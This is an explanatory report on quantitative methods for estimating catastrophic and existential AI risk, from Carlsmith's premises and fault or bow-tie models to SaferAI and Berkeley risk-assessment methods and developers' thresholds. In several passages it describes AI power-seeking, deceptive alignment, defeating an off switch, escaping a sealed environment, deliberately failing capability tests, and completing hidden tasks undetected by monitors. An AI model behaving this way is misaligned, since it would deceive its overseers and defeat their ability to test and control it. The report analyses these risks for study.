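Preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Further down, the tree mostly lists alternatives, such as starting the process with an AI of new design or with a digital copy of a human brain. Barrett and Baum put an "other" box in many places for possibilities they hadn't thought of.

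They gave no overall probability because many inputs were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. One version of the branch on making the AI's goals safe ends in 30 events, each of which would need its own probability.

They were also unsure how some of the boxes fit together. They listed four kinds of safeguard that developers might build in before the AI starts improving itself. If any one of these is enough, all four must fail before the goals become unsafe, which calls for an AND gate. If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others:

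AND gate: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

OR gate: 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

They suggested giving each version of the gate its own probability. An analyst who thought both equally likely would get 50%, but that figure would mostly reflect uncertainty about what makes an AI safe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known numerical estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He is concerned that AI would seek power as a means to its other goals, which is a case of instrumental convergence. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI that wanted to keep its power might also try to stop people from taking it away.

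He considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true:

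| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
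| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise was among the hardest for him to judge. Developers train AI by rewarding measurable behaviour, which doesn't give them direct control over its goals. But testing should reveal many problems before release unless the AI hides them, which only some systems would have a reason to do. Competition might still lead developers to release a system they knew to be risky.

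On the fifth premise, Carlsmith thought a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far less severe than the loss of all human power. Earlier failures might lead to new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems, much as accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. But people might have too little time to react if AI improved quickly, and an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years until seizing power looked worth the risk.

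In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises. Even if the first premise were certain, the product would rise only to 7.9%, so he must have become more worried about at least one later premise or about dangers outside the argument.

### Where multiplication can mislead

People are often reluctant to give any statement a probability close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a chain of ten near-certain steps at most a 35% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith acknowledges the problem but points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't consider this much of a check, because he was already used to thinking about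 the original six premises.

Another error is to estimate each step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to turn out careful or careless. In a careful world, premise 4 has a 40% chance, and premise 5 has a 10% chance if premise 4 comes true. In a careless world, the figures are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's. But if premise 4 comes true and AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, the world is probably a careless one, and premise 5 has about a 52% chance. This raises the total from 5.1% to 6.6%. Carlsmith meant his 40% to take account of the earlier premises, but he warns that this is hard to do.

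The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also didn't include catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, so his figure is a lower limit on the risk from AI as a whole.

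These errors make the risk look too low, but others could make it look too high. Carlsmith suspects that detailed stories about the distant future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody had considered. He also discusses AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his figures but admits this was difficult.

Small disagreements about the steps can also produce a large disagreement about the total. Premises 3 and 5 each have a probability of 40%. Suppose two readers accept everything else in the argument but change those two:

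both at 10%: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.3%

both at 80%: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 20.6%

One reader's answer is 64 times the other's, and there is little evidence to show that either is unreasonable. When Carlsmith tried his own high and low figures, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

A model can also start from ways to avoid disaster. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) sorts these into types and uses them to roughly estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity. With four ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of working if the others have failed, the chance of disaster is about 6%. With a 10% chance for each, it is about 66%. The estimate falls with each way to survive that an analyst adds, while adding routes to disaster raises it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is another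 recent attempt to describe the routes.

### Mapping the disagreement

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to include the competing views in one model, which maps the main claims and how they depend on one another. The map covers how people might build human-level AI, how quickly it might improve, whether training could give it goals its developers didn't intend, which safety research might help, and how people might lose control of AI. Readers can use the map to trace how a disagreement about one claim affects the others.

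The team hoped to collect expert probabilities for the whole map, but first had to find out whether the experts meant the same things by the same words. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking when human-level AI will arrive is unhelpful if people define it differently or reject the idea. The team therefore designed an exercise in which experts sort cards labelled with terms from the debate into groups and explain their choices. At that stage, they had tried it only among themselves. They also thought the map might be more valuable than any numbers they could add to it.

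They produced a working numerical model, but based it on Carlsmith's premises instead of the full map. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the model, in which users can enter their own probabilities or those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about one expert in ten would put it above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. Some reviewers had no overall estimate because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

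The model also lets users give weight to broader arguments, such as the record of earlier technologies. If a user gives Carlsmith's chain three times as much weight as these arguments, and gets 9% from the chain and 1% from the arguments, a simple weighted average is 7%. Users also have to judge what weights to use, and that choice can affect the result as much as the premises do.

The team hoped that a shared model would help opponents agree. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations backed the same plan after using a shared model. That is encouraging, but people can inspect an oil platform and the fish around it. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in 2023 understood each other's arguments well but hardly changed their estimates. A shared model can show where people disagree about AI without giving them the evidence to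 settle it.

Building these models by hand is slow. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes AMTAIR, a follow-up project that aims to turn written arguments into formal models automatically. This could make many arguments easier to compare, but it would not make their probabilities more reliable.

### Could AI actually kill everyone?

A RAND study published in May 2025 examined the end of the path more closely. It considered three ways in which AI might contribute to human extinction, which The Sociable lists as nuclear war, the creation and release of pathogens, and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, explained the findings for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

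RAND's researchers concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to kill everyone and saw pandemics as a bigger threat. Extinction is difficult because even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to find them to cause extinction.

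The study is good evidence against assuming that any very capable AI could easily exterminate humanity. It is weaker evidence that the risk is low, because a much more capable AI might find a method the researchers didn't consider. It has little effect on Carlsmith's total, since his fifth premise requires people to lose power permanently, not to die. Barrett and Baum assumed in their model that losing control to a superintelligence was not in itself a catastrophe, while Carlsmith thought it almost certainly would be, so people who agree about everything an AI might do could still disagree about the existential risk.

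### A bow-tie for loss of control

A June 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, modelled loss of control over AI with a bow-tie diagram and calculated its probability by 2070. The left side of the diagram shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The right side shows six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with barriers that might limit the damage.

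One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it can safely pursue its own. The preprint gives this a starting probability of 20%. Three barriers stand in its way: training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that keep working as AI becomes more capable. Their chances of failure are 60%, 50% and 45%, so the probability that this threat leads to loss of control is:

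0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The same calculation for all six threats gives:

| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that every barrier fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of the wrong values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Defeat of the off switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
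| Malicious use | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The results add up to about 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, a simulation drew each input 1,000 times from a range. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That range is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about AI. The simulation drew each of the 23 uncertain inputs on the left side of the diagram independently, so high values tended to cancel low ones. But the same mistake could affect many inputs. The total would be about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range in the preprint, and about 30% with every input at the top. The preprint reports that even changing only the six starting probabilities moves the result from 8.2% to 17.9%.

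The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently. Engineers found that barriers in reactors can fail together from a common cause. This problem may be worse with advanced AI, because a system clever enough to defeat one barrier might use the same ability to defeat the rest.

The preprint's most reassuring result comes from a mistake, so it gives no reason to expect a mild outcome. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if people lose control, and suggests that safeguards would usually limit the harm. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the answer is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds together six consequences that could all happen at once.

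The inputs come from surveys, reports and earlier estimates, including Carlsmith's. According to the preprint's notes, no source directly gives the figures for many of them. The 60% chance that an AI escapes from a sealed computer environment, for example, is based partly on informal games in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. The preprint cites its agreement with expert estimates as support for its result, but a model built from expert estimates is likely to agree with them.

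The preprint is more useful for showing which assumptions matter most. It finds that the starting probabilities have the largest effect, followed by alignment techniques, which change the total by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. However, it didn't run the same test on limits to computing power, which it lists against three of the six threats. Based on its own figures, these limits would change the total by about 11.5%, slightly more than alignment techniques. Readers can find this omission because the preprint lists its inputs as well as its final percentage.

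## How are nuclear and aviation methods being adapted to AI?

Reactor engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown because they knew how often pumps and valves fail. Developers train an AI system instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates, so nobody can look up how often a given piece of its reasoning goes wrong.

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. They have mostly applied their methods to deliberate misuse, especially cybercrime, where records exist from before criminals had AI. They have hardly applied these methods to human extinction.

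### Listing hazards without a list of parts

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe a method called "PRA for AI" in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They compare modelling a modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Nobody could draw a complete fault tree for such a system, so they chose to cover many hazards roughly instead of a few precisely.

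The assessor starts from a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet
- impact domains, meaning what could suffer harm, such as public infrastructure or people's health

The assessor takes each aspect in turn, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and looks for harms that would become possible. Some harms come from competence, when the AI does something harmful well, and others from incompetence, when it fails at something useful. The two can combine, since an AI that plans well but understands side effects poorly might carry out an unsafe plan efficiently. In more thorough versions, the assessor also considers pairs of aspects, because knowledge that is harmless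 in one system may be dangerous in one with more access.

The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm. Working forward, as in an event tree, the assessor might find that advanced reasoning could let an AI exploit a security flaw, which could disrupt infrastructure. Working backward, as in a fault tree, the assessor might start with mass manipulation of the public and conclude that it would require detailed models of human psychology. Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways harm can spread. For example, small biases in an AI that diagnoses patients could add up over many cases, recur at every hospital with a similar system, and become harder to correct as doctors come to rely on it.

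Finally, the assessor places each scenario in one of six bands for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine for likelihood. The highest likelihood band starts at odds of about 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. To choose a band, the assessor can break the scenario into steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI will have a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that somebody will then misuse it, and a 1% chance that the misuse will cause serious harm:

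0.50 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

With a broad band, the assessor doesn't have to claim to know whether the true figure is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 3,000. A standard table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The final report card also gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that averaging can't hide a serious danger. But the result isn't a total probability. Ten independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, have a combined chance of about 1 in 200, yet the report card would give them the same level as one alone. A separate table counts the scenarios in each band.

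Assessors must write down their evidence and assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if an assumption were wrong. This answers one of the main complaints about the *Reactor Safety Study*, which outside experts found too hard to follow. Recording this doesn't make the judgements more accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues released an early version of the method as a spreadsheet, which was still in its first user tests. Reviewers suggested that assessors practise estimating before they use it.

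### From test scores to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published a narrower and more numerical method in December 2025. They calculate risk by multiplying how often something starts, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm it does. The work has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios that represents the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
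3. Estimate these quantities without AI, from historical records where possible.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability that bear on them, such as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of AI ability.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation.

Suppose that criminals attempt a certain kind of fraud 200 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victims $2 million. Experts then estimate what would happen if the criminals had a particular AI:

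| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | × 1.25 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $60 million | × 3 |

No single change is large, but together they triple the damage. An analyst who tested only whether the AI made each attempt more likely to succeed would have predicted $32 million in damage.

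The figures without AI come from incident reports, case studies and statistics, and a specialist checks them. Murray and colleagues tested this kind of check by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

The figures with AI are harder to find, because few recorded incidents can be clearly linked to AI. Murray and colleagues therefore pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that an AI can reliably do that task but none harder, and to estimate the figure for criminals who have that AI. In the fraud example, the experts might put the chance of success at 6% for an AI that can do only the easiest task and 12% for one that can do them all. When a company builds a new AI,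 it can test the AI on these tasks and use the matching estimate without consulting the experts again.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage each time. Each run uses values from only one expert, so any general pessimism that expert has carries through the whole calculation. This avoids the mistake that made the range in the June 2026 bow-tie model too narrow.

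### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, with a model for each. The team approached 43 human experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts assessed only one of the models, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each person in each of two rounds. To get estimates for all nine models, the team used five simulated experts, copies of a language model instructed to answer as specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

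With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated yearly damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine models. It was higher still for a future AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. AI seemed to increase both the number and quality of attacks, and no single factor explained the increase in damage in every model.

In the other two models, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. If an attack usually costs $1 million but occasionally costs $50 million, the average is well above $1 million. The simulated experts often replaced a lopsided range like this with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowered the average even when they expected little change in the usual cost. The lower estimates are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

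In the model that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates also varied widely, and a few extremely high values pulled their average above at least three-quarters of the outcomes in the simulation.

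Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones were clearly more reliable. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, although the researchers had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The finding that AI raised the risk in most models is more believable than any particular figure, but it also depends mainly on simulated experts.

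These estimates can be proved wrong fairly soon, unlike a forecast of extinction. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage does not rise, the model needs revising. But it may be hard to tell which assumption was wrong, because criminals, defences and AI all change at the same time.

### Has the risk passed a limit?

To judge whether an estimated level of yearly damage is acceptable, somebody has to set a risk threshold, a level of probability and harm above which an activity is unacceptable. In the simplest scheme described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company whose AI exceeds the threshold may choose its own safeguards, but can't proceed until those safeguards bring the risk below it.

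*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to judge whether an AI has crossed a cyber-risk threshold. The network's variables might include the AI's abilities and the strength of the defences against them.

Suppose a company has agreed not to release an AI if there is more than a 10% chance that the release would add $1 billion to yearly fraud losses. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its new AI can run a fraud from start to finish. If the AI can, the chance of losses that large is 20%, and if it can't, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is:

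(0.30 × 0.20) + (0.70 × 0.02) = 7.4%

This is below the limit. The company then runs a test that 90% of AIs with the ability would pass, along with 10% of those without it. The AI passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it has the ability rises from 30% to:

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.30 × 0.90) + (0.70 × 0.10)] ≈ 79%

The chance of losses above $1 billion rises with it:

(0.79 × 0.20) + (0.21 × 0.02) ≈ 16%

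The company would now have to add safeguards. A real network would contain many more variables, and software would update all of them whenever new evidence arrived. Analysts could change one variable at a time to find out which defence would reduce the risk most. They could also reason backward from losses to their cause. If the company had released the AI without testing it and the losses had then passed $1 billion, the chance that the AI had the ability would be 0.06 ÷ 0.074, or 81%.

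Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as if it came from a certain number of past cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of attempts succeed, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten cases. The opinion then counts as two successes in ten attempts. If records show 16 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is 18 in 50, or 36%. With only a handful of real attempts, the expert's opinion would count for more than the records.

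They illustrate the approach with phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money, but don't propose a definitive threshold. They point out that researchers in other fields have used Bayesian networks with little data, for example to study ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants.

### How the SaferAI and Berkeley approaches differ

Jackson and colleagues work at the University of California, Berkeley. Their proposal and the SaferAI method overlap, because Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates. The approaches differ mainly in purpose:

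| | SaferAI method | Berkeley proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate yearly damage with and without AI | Judge whether risk has passed an agreed limit |
| Data needed | Records from before AI, benchmark scores, and expert estimates for each level of ability | Test results, incident records and expert opinion, with regular updates |
| Main weaknesses | Slow work for human experts; likely to underestimate rare, extreme harm | Needs many probabilities and constant maintenance; hard to validate |
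| Progress | Tentative results from nine models | A proposal, illustrated with phishing |

The SaferAI networks calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but an analyst can't use them to work out how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. Jackson and colleagues want a network that analysts can use to answer many such questions, which requires more data. If an outcome depends on five yes-or-no variables, a full table needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and analysts may have evidence for only a few. Simplifying assumptions can reduce the number, but they may be wrong.

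The available data can also be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand for their products. They also note that there is no set of past cases for checking a model of intolerable risk. Even with a perfect model, society would still have to decide which risks are intolerable.

Both approaches depend on tests that reveal what an AI can do. If the AI in the example had failed its test, the estimated chance of huge losses would have fallen to 2.8%. But if it had the ability and failed on purpose, the actual chance would be 20%. Murray and colleagues point out that hidden ability would make the risk look too low in every model at once, like a common-cause failure in a reactor.

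The SaferAI team also assumes, for simplicity, that an attack can't succeed by any route missing from the model, which in effect sets the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line to zero. That may do little harm for a familiar crime over the next 12 months, the period the team had in mind, but it would be much harder to defend for a future AI that might find routes nobody had considered.

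### Prohibitions as well as probabilities

Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five combine firm prohibitions on certain unacceptable outcomes with probability estimates for the wider range of risks, and they recommend the same combination for AI. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure and also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause one.

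An AI developer might similarly accept a rule that no AI may control its own off switch, whatever the estimated risk. Somebody would still have to check that the developer had followed it. An inspector can confirm that an airliner has a second hydraulic system. Checking what equipment a company has connected to an AI is also fairly easy, but nobody can yet prove that a large trained model will never try to get around its restrictions. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that provable guarantees would be the most dependable, and offer their method for systems that lack them.

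### From misuse to extinction

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. They acknowledge that loss of control has no comparable baseline. The fraud example started from 200 attempts a year, but nobody has recorded an AI permanently taking power from humanity, so multiplying the recorded rate would still give zero. An analyst could estimate the probability directly, as Carlsmith did, but would then lose the method's main advantage, which is that it starts from records.

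Biological attacks fall in between, because they are rare enough that the historical record gives only an upper limit on how often they happen without AI, but that limit is useful. Other researchers have begun to estimate how much AI might raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. This work may be more relevant to extinction risk than the cyber models, since RAND's researchers saw pandemics as a bigger threat to human survival than nuclear war or climate change.

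Averages from past events can also miss the rare disasters that matter most, and an existential catastrophe is the most extreme of these. In the fraud example without AI, about ten attempts succeed each year, at a cost of $2 million each. Suppose that one success in 1,000 instead caused a financial crisis costing $10 billion. That would add $100 million to the expected yearly damage, five times as much as the ordinary frauds combined. Yet ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no such crisis. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

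PRA for AI comes closer to covering extinction, because its severity scale extends to global catastrophe and assessors can score events that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues also argue that a Bayesian network can describe the conditions for an unprecedented disaster, though they think the method suits cybersecurity particularly well because more data is available. Without records, the probabilities in either method come largely from expert judgement, and experts' estimates differed widely in the 2022 tournament. For now, these methods are much better suited to estimating how AI will change a person's risk of fraud than to estimating the risk of human extinction.

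## Why do AI developers and regulators make so little use of these methods?

Companies that build advanced AI mostly test what a new model can do, add safeguards if it reaches a set level of ability, and describe the remaining risk in words. This is simpler than probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of the risk-management process, from planning to mitigation, and finds that the use of established methods on the most capable AI "remains comparatively limited".

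Some of the obstacles are technical, but engineers in the 1970s also had little data on meltdowns, and a government agency still paid for the *Reactor Safety Study*. The methods for AI, by contrast, come mainly from small research groups, and no developer has to use them.

### What developers publish

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

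Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher, so it filters dangerous requests, limits who can get exemptions, and protects the model against theft. To classify the model this way, Anthropic didn't have to estimate how many people want such a weapon or how often they would succeed. It would need those estimates to apply a risk threshold, such as a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance that the model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people.

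In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the policies that developers had published by October 2024. OpenAI sorted dangers into low, medium, high and critical, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", and Inflection, a smaller company, set no definite thresholds. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that developers still defined their thresholds largely in words or by capability. One common phrase, "meaningful uplift" to somebody making a biological weapon, identifies a real danger but does not specify how much help is too much.

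A threshold can include a number without measuring risk. For example, Anthropic checks whether its models have caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI development. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports no such doubling by September. That result is some evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't give a probability of harm.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that a model will act against human intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. In 2025 it called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4, and in February 2026 it used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. In June it rated the risk for Claude Sonnet 5 "very low" too. But Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (2026) puts the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so the phrase covers more than one level of risk. Opus 5 was also rated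 "very low" in July. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) described the risk as "low rather than very low", and Opus 5.5 received the same rating three weeks later.

A reader can't tell from these words how much the risk rose. "Very low" could mean 1 in a million to one person and 1 in 1,000 to another, and the change to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase. British safety limits, by contrast, give a probability and a period, such as 1 in 10,000 a year.

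Anthropic's explanation is more informative than the rating. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In Lohn's terms, this sounds like a shift from certainty that no catastrophe will occur to ignorance, which would raise the Plausibility of a catastrophe but not necessarily the Belief.

The fullest account is in Anthropic's August report, which is structured like a safety case. Its argument rests on eight main claims, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about how to apply safety cases to advanced AI as still young.

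Unless a developer ties such words to numbers, two readers can accept both claims and still disagree about the risk:

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misalignment ("very unlikely") | 1% | 5% |
| Safeguards work ("somewhat likely") | 75% | 55% |
| Hidden misalignment and safeguards fail | 0.25% | 2.25% |

The second reader's answer is nine times the first's.

### Why the engineering methods don't transfer easily

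Jackson and colleagues held a workshop for 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to identify obstacles to better risk models. Several of the organisers develop such models, which makes their doubts more persuasive. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view.

The first difficulty is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI might cause harm. Participants thought that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a regulator allows a 1% chance of some disaster, and an analyst who has modelled nine scenarios gets 0.6%. Scenarios the analyst left out could easily add another 0.5%, so the regulator can't conclude from this result that the AI is within the limit and allow its release. A result of 3% could justify stopping the release, if the inputs were sound, because the risk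 would be over the limit even without the missing scenarios.

The parts of a risk model also tend to depend on one another. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, but if one underlying ability decides all three, it succeeds 50% of the time. Analysts can try to estimate these links, but a model with five quantities has 10 pairs to consider, and a model with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified.

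AI also changes much faster than reactors. Anthropic published system cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June 30 and September 22, 2026. The workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, such as when a company releases a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates. At this pace, they might have to update it several times a year. Participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

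Test scores are a poor guide to harm, and even to practical usefulness. Opus 5 did about as well on Anthropic's automated biology tests as an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three attempts are too few to prove much, but an analyst who relied on the automated tests would have missed the difference.

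Unlike a pump, an AI may recognise when it is being tested and behave better. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, which it lists as a limitation of its assessment. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance, but the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's reassurance about that earlier model went further than its evidence, partly because of such awareness.

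Finally, risk models are hard to check because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. Even the baseline for ordinary crime may disappear, because as more criminals use AI, it will become harder to find out how successful they would be without it. The participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI helps novice hackers complete a challenge, then compare the result with the model's figure.

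### Who would set the limit?

Reactor operators calculate the chance of a meltdown because regulators require it. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is 1 in 100,000. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. In its August report, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for automated AI research and the other for new kinds of weapon. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but a reactor operator can't change the legal limit.

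Some workshop participants thought developers should build at least the basic risk models, and that independent evaluators should be able to challenge them. An evaluator that also sells services to a developer would have a conflict of interest. METR and other outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), but the company ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself.

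Participants also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models from many independent teams. Such a body would avoid relying on a single model or company. But the climate panel works by consensus, which lets governments press for lower estimates, and Jackson and colleagues think an AI panel would face similar pressure from developers and governments.

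Competition discourages candour too. If one company reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and its rival writes "very low", customers may conclude that the first company's product is more dangerous, even if the opposite is true. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it slows down in response to a high estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed unilaterally to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei's other proposals, for coordination across the industry and between countries, depend on others agreeing.

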